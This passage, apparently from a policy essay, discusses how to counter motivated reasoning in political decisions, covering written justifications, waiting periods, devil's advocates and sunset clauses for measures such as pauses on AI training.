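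Asking politicians to justify their judgments may backfire. Christensen and Moynihan's *Motivated reasoning and policy information* found that politicians resist attempts to reduce motivated reasoning more than the general public does. When politicians had to justify their evaluations, they relied more on their existing attitudes and less on the information in front of them. Politicians who are used to defending positions may respond to a request for reasons by defending the view they already hold. Asking for written reasons may work better with advisers who don't have to defend a position publicly.

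Waiting before deciding lets a first feeling fade and gives staff time to check the facts. Although Amodei's proposed waiting period is meant to give people time to test a new model, it shows that the industry can discuss delays in exact numbers of days. Waiting alone may not be enough, because the first frame in Druckman and Bolsen's nanotechnology experiment still affected judgments ten days later. A delay is more likely to help if someone is assigned to present the best case against the first view during that time.

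Waiting is dangerous if the alarm is justified, so officials sometimes have to act on a first judgment, but they can make the measure temporary. The loan experiment suggests that an ordinary review will not be enough, because more than 80% of the MPs in it voted to continue a programme that had missed its target. If a pause on AI training or an exemption from safety rules ends automatically unless legislators pass it again, its supporters have to argue for it again, using what they have learned since.
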